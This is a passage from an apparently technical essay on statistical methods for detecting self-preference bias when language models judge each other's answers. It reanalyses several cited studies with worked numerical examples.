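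The leave-one-out results overstate Qwen's share of the effect. Without the Qwen judge, the overall lift falls by nearly half, from 6.7 to 3.7 points, while removing any other judge leaves 7.1 to 9.1. But Awuni and colleagues removed only the judge. Qwen's answers, the best in the table, now appeared only among the comparison cells, where they raised the average and so reduced the lift. Removing the Yi judge has the opposite effect and gives 9.1, because the worst answers stay among the comparisons. Subtracting each family's average standing first brings both figures to between 6 and 7. A leave-one-out test should therefore drop the judge and its answers together, or double-centre the table first.

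The replications are more informative. On 62 prompts held back from the exploratory analysis, the overall lift was 6.2 points. When the smaller model from each family judged the same answers at higher numerical precision, the lift was 6.6 points. All four families again had positive lifts, though with fewer prompts neither Qwen's nor Llama's was clearly different from zero.

### A worked example with five models

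Pointwise scores need the full double-centring. Zhu and colleagues published a table of scores from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversation questions. The five models are GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Here each row is a judge, and the self-judging cells are in bold:

| Judge | Gemini | GPT | Claude | Llama | Qwen | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
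| Gemini | **9.88** | 9.71 | 9.62 | 8.58 | 7.16 | 8.99 |
| GPT | 8.20 | **8.67** | 7.91 | 6.90 | 6.09 | 7.55 |
| Claude | 8.68 | 8.49 | **8.52** | 7.26 | 5.99 | 7.79 |
| Llama | 8.98 | 8.81 | 9.06 | **8.71** | 8.39 | 8.79 |
| Qwen | 8.02 | 7.91 | 7.96 | 7.87 | **8.02** | 7.96 |
| **Column mean** | 8.75 | 8.72 | 8.61 | 7.86 | 7.13 | 8.22 |

For GPT, double-centring gives 8.67 − 7.55 − 8.72 + 8.22, or about +0.61 using unrounded values. The next table lists this figure and the two simpler contrasts for each model.

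| Model | Row contrast | Column contrast | Double-centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +0.08 | +1.11 | +1.15 |
| GPT | +1.40 | −0.06 | +0.61 |
| Gemini | +1.11 | +1.41 | +0.35 |
| Claude | +0.92 | −0.12 | +0.33 |
| Llama | −0.10 | +1.06 | +0.27 |

The three measures give very different results. GPT appears the most biased judge in the row contrast, largely because its answers are good. It appears fair in the column contrast because it is the strictest of the five judges. Llama's generosity towards every model appears in the column contrast as a point of self-preference. With both means removed, all five models favour themselves, and Qwen does so by far the most.

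Qwen's result seems to fit the rest of the table. Zhu and colleagues note that Qwen ranks last by consensus but ties for first in its own judgment. They regard this as consistent with self-preference, but there is a simpler explanation.

### A judge that scores everyone alike

Qwen gave all five models average scores between 7.87 and 8.02. Each average has a 95% margin of error of at least 0.15, so Qwen barely distinguished between the models. Qwen scored itself 0.06 above its own average for all five models, and the panel scored Qwen's answers 1.09 below the pool's average. These two gaps add up to Qwen's self-preference score of +1.15. Nearly all of the apparent self-preference therefore comes from a gap between Qwen's answers and the other models' that Qwen's scores didn't reflect. If Qwen had given every model exactly 8, its self-preference score would still have been about +1.09.

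On MindEval, the mental-health benchmark in the same paper, Qwen gave the other models between 3.70 and 4.04 on a scale from 1 to 5 and itself 3.26, the lowest of the five scores it gave. Double-centring the table still gives Qwen a self-preference of +0.65, because the other judges scored its answers much lower than 3.26.

The problem is that the additive model allows judges to differ in leniency but not in how far they spread their scores. Give each judge a spread *s*<sub>j</sub>, which is 1 for the average judge and 0 for a judge that scores everyone the same:

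score = *μ* + *a*<sub>j</sub> + *s*<sub>j</sub> × *b*<sub>m</sub>

This formula includes no favouritism. But double-centring treats every spread as 1, so the difference appears as a pair effect of (*s*<sub>j</sub> − 1) × *b*<sub>m</sub>. When a model judges its own writing, this effect is positive if the model is a weak writer with a spread below 1, or a strong writer with a spread above 1. If the better models are also the more discerning judges, the whole diagonal can be positive without any favouritism.

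*Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) finds that larger models generally separate good answers from bad ones better, though not in every model family. In the MT-Bench table, the scores given by the three strongest models span more than 2.5 points, while Llama's span 0.67 and Qwen's span 0.15.

One way to allow for this is to predict a judge's score for itself from the way it scores the others. For each of the other four models, take the average score from the remaining judges and the score from Qwen, and fit a straight line:

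| Evaluated model | Average from the other four judges | Score from Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 8.94 | 8.02 |
| GPT | 8.92 | 7.91 |
| Claude | 8.78 | 7.96 |
| Llama | 7.86 | 7.87 |

The slope is 0.09, so a one-point difference in the other judges' scores corresponds to a difference of less than a tenth of a point in Qwen's. The other judges gave Qwen's own answers 6.91, for which the line predicts a score of about 7.78 from Qwen. Qwen actually gave them 8.02, so the gap is about 0.24 instead of 1.15.

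This calculation is only an illustration, and Zhu and colleagues do not make it. A line fitted to four points predicts poorly, especially this far below the lowest of them. The 95% prediction interval runs from about 7.3 to 8.3, so even the remaining 0.24 may be due to chance.

The same calculation for the other judges gives +0.79 for GPT, +0.17 for Claude, +0.07 for Gemini and +0.06 for Llama. GPT is now the most suspicious case, instead of Qwen, and is the only judge whose score for itself falls outside the prediction interval. I would not treat that as strong evidence of favouritism either, because GPT's gap on MindEval is only 0.14.

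 This result, too, rests on four points.

In a larger study, flat judges produced apparent self-preference. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models each make 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7, without knowing which model had made each one. In a regression that adjusted for each judge's leniency and the quality of each model's selections, self-preference was +0.18 points (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.23).

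Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. Without these two judges, the estimate of self-preference fell to +0.003 (−0.05 to 0.06). Yet neither scored its own selections much differently from the others' (+0.04 and −0.08), so most of their apparent favouritism probably came from the correction for quality. When Chae and colleagues kept all ten judges but let self-preference vary between judges, the estimate stayed at +0.18, but its interval widened to include zero.

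The confound also weakens the evidence from *Composition, Not Conversation*. The paper has eleven positive self-judging cells, and the weakest model's is the largest. We would expect this pattern if the weaker models also varied their scores less when judging.

Guessing can look like favouritism even in pairwise verdicts and rankings, because a judge that guesses will give every model about half the points, or a middling average rank. In the four-family study, a judge that supported all families equally would have given Yi 50%, a lift of 7.9 points over the 42.1% it got from the other judges. Yi's actual lift was 7.6 points, so guessing could explain it. Yi was about as consistent as the average judge on the panel, which is evidence against guessing but doesn't rule it out. Guessing is a weaker explanation for Gemma's lift, since equal support would account for only 4.1 of its 8.4 points.

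The confound disappears for a model whose answers are of average quality, because its standing *b* is zero and multiplying it by the judge's spread still gives zero. This makes GPT-5.6 Sol the most convincing case of favouritism in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*. The other judges place its answers at about 4.7 on average, close to the middle of a ranking of eight. Sol places them at about 1.7, a gap that neither flat nor sharp judging would produce.

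For other models, the researcher has to estimate each judge's spread. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) does this by giving each judge its own discrimination parameter, and finds that judges differ substantially. Fitting the line to hundreds of individual answers would be much better than fitting it to four averages, and including some bad answers among the anchors would avoid extrapolation.

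A low slope is hard to interpret, however, because random disagreement also lowers it. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), judges' essay scores have slopes of 0.29 to 0.44 against the average of two human raters' scores. The comparable slope for one human rater against the other is only about 0.50.

### Biases that all judges share

None of these subtractions can expose a bias that every judge shares, because they count it as part of a model's standing. If all five judges in the MT-Bench table gave GPT's answers an extra point for their formatting, every pair effect would stay the same.

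Agreement between judges can't separate favouritism from quality, because judges that agree could all be wrong. The three judges in *K-Bench* ranked the nine models in almost the same order but differed on how good the models were. Two judges gave two of the models an average of at least 8, the score for work that a scientist in the field would accept with minor edits. GPT-5.6 Sol gave none of the models an average that high. The table can't show which judge is right.

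Pair effects are also relative, so a judge that scores its rivals too low looks like one that scores itself too high. Sol gave Claude Opus 5, its closest competitor, 6.40, while the other two judges gave it 8.15 and 8.29. That low score accounts for part of Sol's +0.83. Only a measure of quality from outside the panel can show whether Sol was unfair to Claude or saw faults that the others missed.

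## What can serve as an independent measure of quality?

A reference score is a measure of an answer's quality that does not come from the judge under test. Researchers get these scores from people, outside models, answer keys, pairs of answers matched for quality, and the other judges in the study.

All of these measures contain errors, but some errors are harmless. If people rate every answer half a point too low, the comparison between a judge's own answers and everyone else's stays the same. Errors are harmful when they are larger or smaller for the judge's own answers than for the others, because the analysis will count the difference as self-preference.

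### Human ratings

The most complete method for using human ratings comes from *Play Favorites*. Nine models from four developers answered 596 prompts, about two-thirds of them questions and requests and the rest articles to summarise. The same nine models then scored all 5,364 answers on six dimensions: completeness, conciseness, logical robustness, logical correctness, helpfulness and faithfulness. Three trained annotators rated every answer with the same rubric, and the average of their ratings is the reference score in this regression:

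judge's score = *α* + *δ*<sub>j</sub> + *β*<sub>j</sub> × reference + *γ*<sub>j</sub> × own + *λ*<sub>F</sub> × relative + *η*<sub>d</sub> + error

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *α* | General level of the scores |
| *δ*<sub>j</sub> | Leniency of judge *j* |
| *β*<sub>j</sub> | How far judge *j*'s score rises when the reference score rises by one point |
| *γ*<sub>j</sub> × own | Self-preference; "own" is 1 for the judge's own answers and 0 for all others |
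| *λ*<sub>F</sub> × relative | Family preference; "relative" is 1 for answers by other models in the judge's family |
| *η*<sub>d</sub> | Adjustment for the dimension, such as helpfulness |

Suppose *β* is 0.8, *γ* is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. If a rival's answer has a reference score of 0.5, the judge gives it 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The judge gives its own equally good answer 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65. In the regression, *δ* accounts for leniency, and *β* accounts for judges that compress their scores into a narrow range.

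The two GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet hardly did, and Llama 3 8B penalised its own answers, especially for faithfulness. The Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models from their own families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. Self-preference was around 0.02, small but enough to change the order of models whose scores are bunched near the top of the scale.

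The method assumes that self-preference is the only systematic difference between human and LLM judgments. A judge that both favors and writes long answers could violate this assumption, but adding a separate length term for each judge barely changed the estimates.

### How noise in the ratings imitates favouritism

Random errors in human ratings do more damage than one might expect. For example, a judge with no favouritism might score every answer at its true quality, and its own answers might be better than its rivals' by 0.5 points on average. If people's ratings of these answers have a reliability of 0.6, 60% of the variation in them comes from true quality and 40% is noise.

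Now take one answer by the judge and one by a rival, both with the same human rating. They are probably not equally good. Part of any unusually high or low rating is luck, so the best guess at an answer's true quality lies only 60% of the way from its author's average to the rating. The authors' averages differ by 0.5, and 40% of that difference remains:

(1 − 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.2

If a judge's answers are 0.2 points better than its rivals' and it scores them all correctly, the regression will show a self-preference of 0.2, however many answers it covers. If the judge's answers are worse, the estimate will be negative, and a fair judge will appear biased against itself.

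This is a serious concern for *Play Favorites*, where the annotators' average Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.28. If we treat alpha as the reliability of one rating, the standard formula gives a reliability of about 0.54 for the average of three ratings, ranging from 0.33 for logical robustness to 0.73 for helpfulness and completeness. Nearly half of any true difference in quality would then remain after the correction, so a true difference of about 0.04 would be enough to produce an apparent self-preference of 0.02.

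Some of the results fit this explanation. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the strongest models and seemed to favour their own answers, while Llama 3 8B was among the weakest and seemed to do the opposite. Removing the weakest models' answers, which narrows the differences in quality, slightly reduced every judge's self-preference. But GPT-3.5 Turbo doesn't fit, since noise should make an older, weaker model appear to underrate its own answers.

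*Play Favorites* responds first that all three annotators agreed on 81% of the ratings, and that alpha tends to be low when nearly every answer gets the same mark. But raters who give almost everything full marks will agree often and still provide little information about which of two good answers is better. The paper's second response is that the self-preference persisted when scores from judges in other families replaced the human ratings. Those scores are also imperfect measures of quality, though, so they could leave part of the quality difference unadjusted and bias the estimate in the same direction.

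More raters per answer would help, but starting from a reliability of 0.28, reaching 0.9 takes about 23 ratings per answer. Estimating the reliability from the repeated ratings and correcting the regression for it needs fewer ratings, but requires keeping the individual ratings.

Individual ratings also provide a human baseline for a judge's agreement with people. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) recommend grouping items by how much the human raters agreed and, within each group, comparing the judge with a person whose ratings were held out. Casu and colleagues' data illustrate why a human comparison is needed. Their best judge's chance-corrected agreement with five annotators was only 0.32, but each annotator's agreement with the other four was between 0.30 and 0.41.

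### Panels of outside models

*Beyond the Surface* replaces human raters with a panel of three models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The panel votes on each pair of answers, and the majority verdict is the "gold judgment". The DBG score (the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge) is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the panel gives those same answers.

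For example, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The panel gave the same Qwen answers 54.5%, so Qwen's DBG score is −2.2 points. Comparing Qwen's judgments with Llama's instead would make Qwen seem to favour itself, because Llama gave those answers only 50.0%.

DBG scores are hard to compare between judges, for a reason that follows from the model behind them. *Beyond the Surface* treats the chance that a judge picks its own answer as

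*σ*(*δ* + *b*), where *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>)

Here *δ* is the difference in quality between the two answers and *b* is the judge's bias. For a fair judge *b* is zero, so the DBG score is the average of *σ*(*δ* + *b*) − *σ*(*δ*). The same bias produces a smaller score when one answer is clearly better:

| Difference in quality, *δ* | Fair judge picks its own answer | Judge with *b* = 0.5 does so | DBG score |
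|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 62.2% | 12.2 points |
| 1.5 | 81.8% | 88.1% | 6.3 points |
| 3 | 95.3% | 97.1% | 1.8 points |

Results for two reasoning models tested against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct show how much this matters. QwQ-32B won 92.4% of the comparisons according to the panel and 93.0% according to itself, for a DBG score of 0.6 points. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B won 49.0% according to the panel and 53.8% according to itself, for a score of 4.8 points. By this score, the DeepSeek model looks eight times as biased as QwQ, but the ratio falls to about two if we convert the win rates to log-odds, the scale on which *b* is added. Even this ratio is rough, because QwQ's 0.6 points amount to three verdicts out of 500.

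Larger models had lower DBG scores, but random guessing by the small models could produce the same trend. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct scored 41.7 points and the 14B version scored 2.1. A judge that picks at random gives itself a 50% win rate, so it would also score 41.7 if the panel gave its answers a win rate of 8.3%. That win rate is plausible for a 0.5B model against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

The panel's own biases are the main risk. The method works if they are small or cancel out, and *Beyond the Surface* tried to make this more likely by using different models for the panel and the judges under test. But some panel members are related to judges. Google makes both Gemini, a panel member, and Gemma, a judge. Another judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, was distilled from a close relative of DeepSeek-V3, which is also on the panel. If panel members favour related models, the gold win rate is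 too high and the DBG score too low.

On 100 prompts, the panel gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct a 66% win rate over the 8B version, encouragingly close to the 63% from human annotators. The panel and the annotators agreed on 74 of the individual verdicts, so many of their disagreements cancelled out in the win rates. But any preference for or against Llama models would also have cancelled out, because both models are Llamas. A check that paired models from different families would be more informative.

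### Answers that can be checked

An answer key provides a reference score that doesn't depend on anyone's taste. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Chen, Wei and colleagues used 500 mathematics problems, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, and programming tasks with automatic tests. Eleven judges from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven models, seeing each pair in both orders.

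The most useful pairs are those in which exactly one answer is correct. Chen and colleagues calculate two figures from them:

- the legitimate self-preference ratio: of the pairs in which the judge picks its own answer, the share in which that answer is correct;
- the harmful self-preference propensity: of the pairs in which the judge's own answer is wrong, the share in which the judge picks it anyway.

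Both figures tend to rise with a model's ability. When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer to a mathematics problem, it was right 96.6% of the time. When its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on the factual questions.

These results are compatible because a strong model is seldom wrong. Here is an invented example with 100 pairs for each of two judges:

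| | Strong judge | Weak judge |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer correct | 95 pairs | 40 pairs |
| Picks its own when it is correct | 94 of 95 | 28 of 40 |
| Picks its own when it is wrong | 4 of 5 | 24 of 60 |
| Legitimate ratio | 94 of 98 (96%) | 28 of 52 (54%) |
| Harmful propensity | 80% | 40% |

The legitimate ratio is a poor test of fairness. If the strong judge always picked its own answer without reading the other one, its ratio would still be 95%. Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models prefer their own answers mostly because those answers are better. That is true of their choices in total, but it doesn't show how these judges would treat an equally good answer from another source.

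The harmful propensity is closer to a measure of bias, but the study has no baseline for it. A model that got a problem wrong may be unable to recognise the correct solution, whoever wrote the wrong one. The problems a strong model gets wrong are also likely to be hard, with tempting wrong answers. Since no other judge saw the same pairs, the study can't separate these explanations from favouritism. A fair comparison would need a similar wrong answer from another model.

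Answer keys also limit what researchers can study. Many judges grade advice, summaries and conversation, for which no key exists. Even in mathematics, a key usually covers only the final result, so two answers that reach it count as equal even if one explains the method badly.

### Pairs of equal quality

A fair judge has no reason to prefer its own answer to one that is equally good. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) bases its measure on this idea. It is the 20-model study that Tech Times reported on.

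The 20 models answered 100 prompts, and two outside models, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers from 0 to 10. Two answers to the same prompt counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Scoring all 2,000 answers cost $77.81. Yang and colleagues estimate that human ratings would have cost $5,000 to $7,500.

Each model then judged equal pairs that included its own answer, in both orders. Its bias score is the share of these pairs in which it picked its own answer both times, minus a baseline. The baseline is the share of equal pairs by two other models in which it picked a designated answer both times. LongCat-Flash-Chat scored +30.7 points (74.1% against a baseline of 43.4%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the most negative score, −22.9 points (19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%). Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' answers, and three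 scored close to zero.

Seven of the 20 models failed a basic competence test, choosing the better answer less than 80% of the time on pairs whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Kimi-K2-Thinking chose it only 51% of the time, so its bias of −10.2 points means little. Of the 13 models that passed, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points and four favoured others by more than 8.

The baseline allows for judges that often change their verdict with the order of the answers, but it can't remove a preference for length or style, although Yang and colleagues expected it to. Its formula counts every pair by two other models twice, once with each answer as the designated one, so the baseline equals half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. A judge that always picks the longer answer therefore has a baseline of 50%. If its own answers are always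 the longest, it will pick them every time and get a bias of +50 points, even though its verdicts don't depend on who wrote the answers. Having other judges decide the same pairs would reveal this.

Matching answers on a noisy score leaves some difference in quality between them, as controlling for noisy human ratings does. The two scoring models' ratings correlated at 0.66 and differed by 0.54 points on average, twice the margin that defines an equal pair. If we treat that correlation as the reliability of one scorer, the average of two has a reliability of about 0.79, and about a fifth of the usual difference in quality between two models remains in their "equal" pairs. Models that write better answers would then appear to favour their own even if they were unbiased. Yang and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's average quality and its bias, so the remaining difference in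 quality is unlikely to be the main source of their results.

They also had three experts group 1,000 answers by quality, and these groups matched the labels from the scores for 79.8% of pairs. The researchers had deliberately chosen many close cases, which are harder to agree on, so the match is better than the figure suggests.

As a remedy, four of the most biased judges compared answers on five separate criteria and took the majority verdict, which reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

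### The average of the other judges

The easiest reference score to obtain comes from data the study already has. When several judges score every answer in a shared pool, the average score from all judges except the one under test can serve as the reference.

Casu and colleagues used this method to compare two kinds of language model. Most models are autoregressive, meaning they write one word or word fragment after another. Diffusion models start with a block of placeholder text and refine many positions at once. Their shared pool contained three models of each kind, which all answered the same 150 prompts. The researchers fitted a regression for each judge to the 5,400 scores from 1 to 10:

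judge's score = *α* + *β* × average of the other five judges + *γ* × own + *λ* × same kind + error

As in *Play Favorites*, *γ* is self-preference. The new term, *λ*, is extra credit for answers by other models of the judge's own kind.

| Judge | Kind | Self-preference, *γ* | Same-kind preference, *λ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Autoregressive | +0.82 | +0.09 |
| DiffusionGemma | Diffusion | +0.54 | −0.46 |
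| Nemotron-3-Super | Autoregressive | +0.49 | −0.03 |
| Mercury-2 | Diffusion | +0.27 | −0.04 |
| LLaDA-2.1-flash | Diffusion | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Autoregressive | −0.03 | −0.21 |
| All six together | | +0.38 | −0.07 |

The self-preference estimates for the first four judges in the table are statistically significant. Among the same-kind preference estimates, only those for DiffusionGemma and Claude Haiku 4.5 are significant, and both are negative.

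DiffusionGemma's result may partly reflect family preference. Its developers made it by retraining Gemma 4, one of the three autoregressive models on the panel. If DiffusionGemma overrates Gemma 4's answers, it raises the autoregressive average and makes the other diffusion models look underrated. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Because Gemma 4 is only one of the three models in that average, it would need a bonus of about 1.4 points to produce a coefficient of −0.46, and no judge on the panel gave even its own answers a bonus that large.

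Leaving out only the judge under test causes a more general problem. The other judges also favour themselves, so each of them raises the reference score for its own answers. Suppose six judges each add 0.5 points to their own answers, and every answer deserves a 7:

| Answer by | Score from the judge under test | Average of the other five judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge under test | 7.5 | 7.0 | +0.5 |
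| Any other model | 7.0 | 7.1 | −0.1 |

The reference for another model's answer is 7.1 because one of the five judges wrote it and gave it 7.5. The judge under test seems to underrate that answer by 0.1, so its estimated self-preference is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. In general, if *J* judges all favour themselves by *s* and the slope *β* is 1, the estimate is

*s* + *s* / (*J* − 1) = *s* × *J* / (*J* − 1)

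With six judges, the estimate is 20% too high. Correcting this would reduce Casu and colleagues' overall figure from +0.38 to about +0.32. An unbiased judge can also appear to favour itself, by 0.1 if the other five each add 0.5 to the scores of their own answers.

The remedy is to leave both the judge under test and the answer's author out of the reference. When judge A scores an answer by B, the reference is the average of the scores from C, D, E and F. Casu and colleagues tried three other references, including one without judges of the same kind as the judge under test, but none consistently leaves out the author. If the pool includes other models from the author's family, it is safer to leave them out too, provided enough judges remain. With a pool of three, removing the judge and the author leaves a single judge as the reference for most answers.

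### How large shared errors can be

Averaging the judges' scores does not remove an error they all share, just as the double-centred tables did not reveal it. *CARE* (2026) attributes such errors to common preferences for length or style and to similarities in training, and finds that averages and majority votes may then improve results little or even make them worse.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) provides a possible example. People and a panel of three LLM judges rated how verbose 25 models were. The judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, while the human ratings had a correlation of only 0.44.

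However, the comparison exaggerates the difference because the human ratings were noisy, with a reliability of only 0.31 for verbosity. Dividing 0.44 by the square root of 0.31, the usual correction for unreliability, gives about 0.79, which is not far from the judges' 0.87.

The evidence for a shared error is much stronger in *Beyond Consensus* (2025). Jain, Ahmed and colleagues had 14 models each write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then classify all the models' feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid.

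Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Overall accuracy doesn't show this weakness because most of the feedback was valid. A judge that accepts 96% of valid items and catches 25% of invalid ones is right about 91% of the time, while one that accepts everything is right 92.5% of the time.

Voting did little to solve the problem. The majority verdict caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, so anyone using it as a reference score would accept about four-fifths of that feedback as valid. A rule that rejected feedback whenever at least four of the 14 judges objected caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid items.

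Jain and colleagues got better results by combining the judges with some human labels. If a share *g* of a model's feedback is valid, and a judge accepts a share *v*<sup>+</sup> of valid items and catches a share *v*<sup>−</sup> of invalid ones, the judge's acceptance rate should be

*P* = *g* × *v*<sup>+</sup> + (1 − *g*) × (1 − *v*<sup>−</sup>)

With *v*<sup>+</sup> = 0.96 and *v*<sup>−</sup> = 0.25, a model whose feedback is 92.5% valid gets an acceptance rate of 94.4%, and one whose feedback is 80% valid gets 91.8%. The judge reduces a 12.5-point difference to 2.6 points. A researcher who knows *v*<sup>+</sup> and *v*<sup>−</sup> can recover *g* from the acceptance rate, but this multiplies any error in that rate by almost five.

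Jain and colleagues reduced that error by fitting all 14 judges at once, using human labels for five models. Their largest error in estimating a model's share of valid feedback was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the four-objection rule and 17.6 for the worst single judge. The method assumes that a judge catches the same share of errors whichever model made them. It will therefore overrate a model whose errors the judges are unusually likely to miss, and a judge may be unusually likely to miss its own.

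## Does a judge favour itself, or does it guess on questions it cannot answer?

Chen and colleagues measure harmful self-preference propensity only on questions the judge got wrong, where it may also be unable to tell which answer is right. A judge that guesses will pick its own wrong answer half the time, or a third of the time if the prompt allows ties and it chooses evenly among the three options. It would pick that answer just as often if another model had written it.

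Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that most of the self-preference in earlier studies comes from judges guessing on questions they cannot answer. They repeated four earlier designs and added the missing baseline, another model's wrong answer to the same question.

### Unearned credit and unrecognised merit

Roytburg and colleagues start from the same difference as the DBG score, the judge's votes for its own answers minus the wins those answers deserved, and split it into two terms:

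bias = (1 − *A*) × *U* − *A* × (1 − *L*)

*A* is the share of comparisons the judge's answers deserve to win. *U* is how often the judge votes for its own answer when that answer deserves to lose, and *L* is how often it does so when the answer deserves to win. The first term measures the judge's undeserved wins, and the second measures its undeserved losses.

Here is an invented example with 100 comparisons for each of two judges:

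| | Careful judge | Guessing judge |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer deserves to win | 70 | 70 |
| Votes for it | 63 | 35 |
| Own answer deserves to lose | 30 | 30 |
| Votes for it anyway | 15 | 15 |
| Unearned credit | 15 points | 15 points |
| Unrecognised merit | 7 points | 35 points |
| Bias | +8 points | −20 points |

Both judges give themselves the same unearned credit, but the guessing judge also fails to recognise half of its own good answers, so its overall bias is negative. Chen and colleagues' harmful propensity includes only *U*.

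Roytburg and colleagues concentrate on *U* because they consider only unearned credit harmful. They found no favouritism in *L*, although a judge that likes its own work should also recognise more of its own merit. When the judge's answer deserved to win, judges on average gave it no more support than another model's equally successful answer (a difference of −0.06 percentage points). But when it deserved to lose, they gave it 1.97 points more.

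### The substitute test

Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia. The judge answered "Sydney" and its opponent answered "Canberra". The test then runs as follows, with invented numbers:

1. Show the judge both answers, in both orders, and record the average probability it gives to a vote for its own answer: 60%.
2. Find other models that also got the question wrong. One answered "Melbourne" and another answered "Sydney".
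3. Put each of these substitutes in place of the judge's own answer, keep the opponent's answer, and record the votes again: 42% for "Melbourne" and 56% for the other model's "Sydney", an average of 49%.
4. Subtract the substitutes' average from the judge's vote for itself: 60 − 49 = 11 points.
5. Repeat this for every question that the judge got wrong and the opponent got right, and test whether the average difference is above zero.

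The last step is a paired *t*-test on *N* questions:

*t* = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √*N*)

Pairing keeps the question and the opponent's answer the same on both sides of each subtraction, so a hard question cannot create a difference by itself.

The study covers 37,448 comparisons, 16 models and nine datasets. Five of the datasets have no answer key: general instructions, truthfulness, translation and two collections of news summaries. For the first three, a panel of outside models decides which answer should have lost. For the news summaries, GPT-5.2 decides.

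### What is left after the subtraction

Some of the results, with the substitute's share worked out from the other two figures:

| Judge | Task | Votes for own wrong answer | Votes for substitute | Excess | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU (factual knowledge) | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 | 58 |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval (general instructions) | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 | 324 |
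| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 (mathematics) | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AlpacaEval | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 | 1,476 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MATH500 | 48.1% | 49.6% | −1.5 | 71 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 | 210 |
| GPT-4 | XSum (news summaries) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 | 104 |

The votes of the two smallest Qwen models in the table are near 50% whoever wrote the wrong answer, as they would be if the models were guessing. The larger Qwen models don't fit this pattern, and on MMLU the excess rises steadily with size, from 2.8 points for the 3B model to 19.3 for the 72B model.

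Roytburg and colleagues report that evaluator uncertainty accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference. This figure is the average percentage reduction across the 50 combinations of judge and dataset outside news summarisation. In those combinations, judges voted for their own wrong answers 38.8% of the time on average and for the answers substituted for them 34.0% of the time, a difference of 4.8 percentage points.

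With the four summarisation results included, 28 of 54 combinations still show a significant excess, and 21 are at or below zero. The significant combinations include seven of eleven judges on MMLU, seven of eleven on code, and all six combinations in translation and truthfulness, but only two of eleven judges in mathematics. The paper's text counts five mathematics judges at or below zero, but its table shows seven. The conference page for *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* describes 89.6% as the share of reported instances with no sign of true self-preference, which can't be right if half the combinations remain significant.

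The percentage is also a poor measure of favouritism because it depends on how often the judge fails. If a judge votes for its own wrong answers 50% of the time and for substitutes 45% of the time, the substitutes account for 90% of its self-preference. For a more careful judge with rates of 10% and 5%, they account for only half. Authorship adds five percentage points in both cases, so this difference is the number to report.

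Strong models have few failed questions left to analyse, so estimates of their excess are imprecise. Qwen2.5-72B's excess in mathematics is estimated from 20 questions, and its p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 30 points. Small samples can also make a real preference look like a null result. Qwen2.5-7B has an excess of 9.4 points in mathematics on 29 questions and just misses significance (p = 0.051). Small samples do not explain most of the 26 non-significant results, though, since 21 of them show no positive excess.

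Other work from 2026 gives mixed support. Chae and colleagues got a near-zero estimate when they excluded their two flat judges, and they present it as further evidence of a measurement artefact. Their story-element task has no wrong answers, so it tests the general suspicion but not this control. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites an experiment by Guey and Bougault in which a program checked which answers were valid. They found no self-preference in four mid-tier model families, but could not exclude effects smaller than 13 points, which would include most of the excesses that Roytburg and colleagues found.

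### Are two wrong answers equally bad?

The test assumes that the substitute is as bad as the answer it replaces. Matching on the outcome does not guarantee this, because one model may make a small slip at the end of a long calculation while another writes nonsense, and both answers count as wrong.

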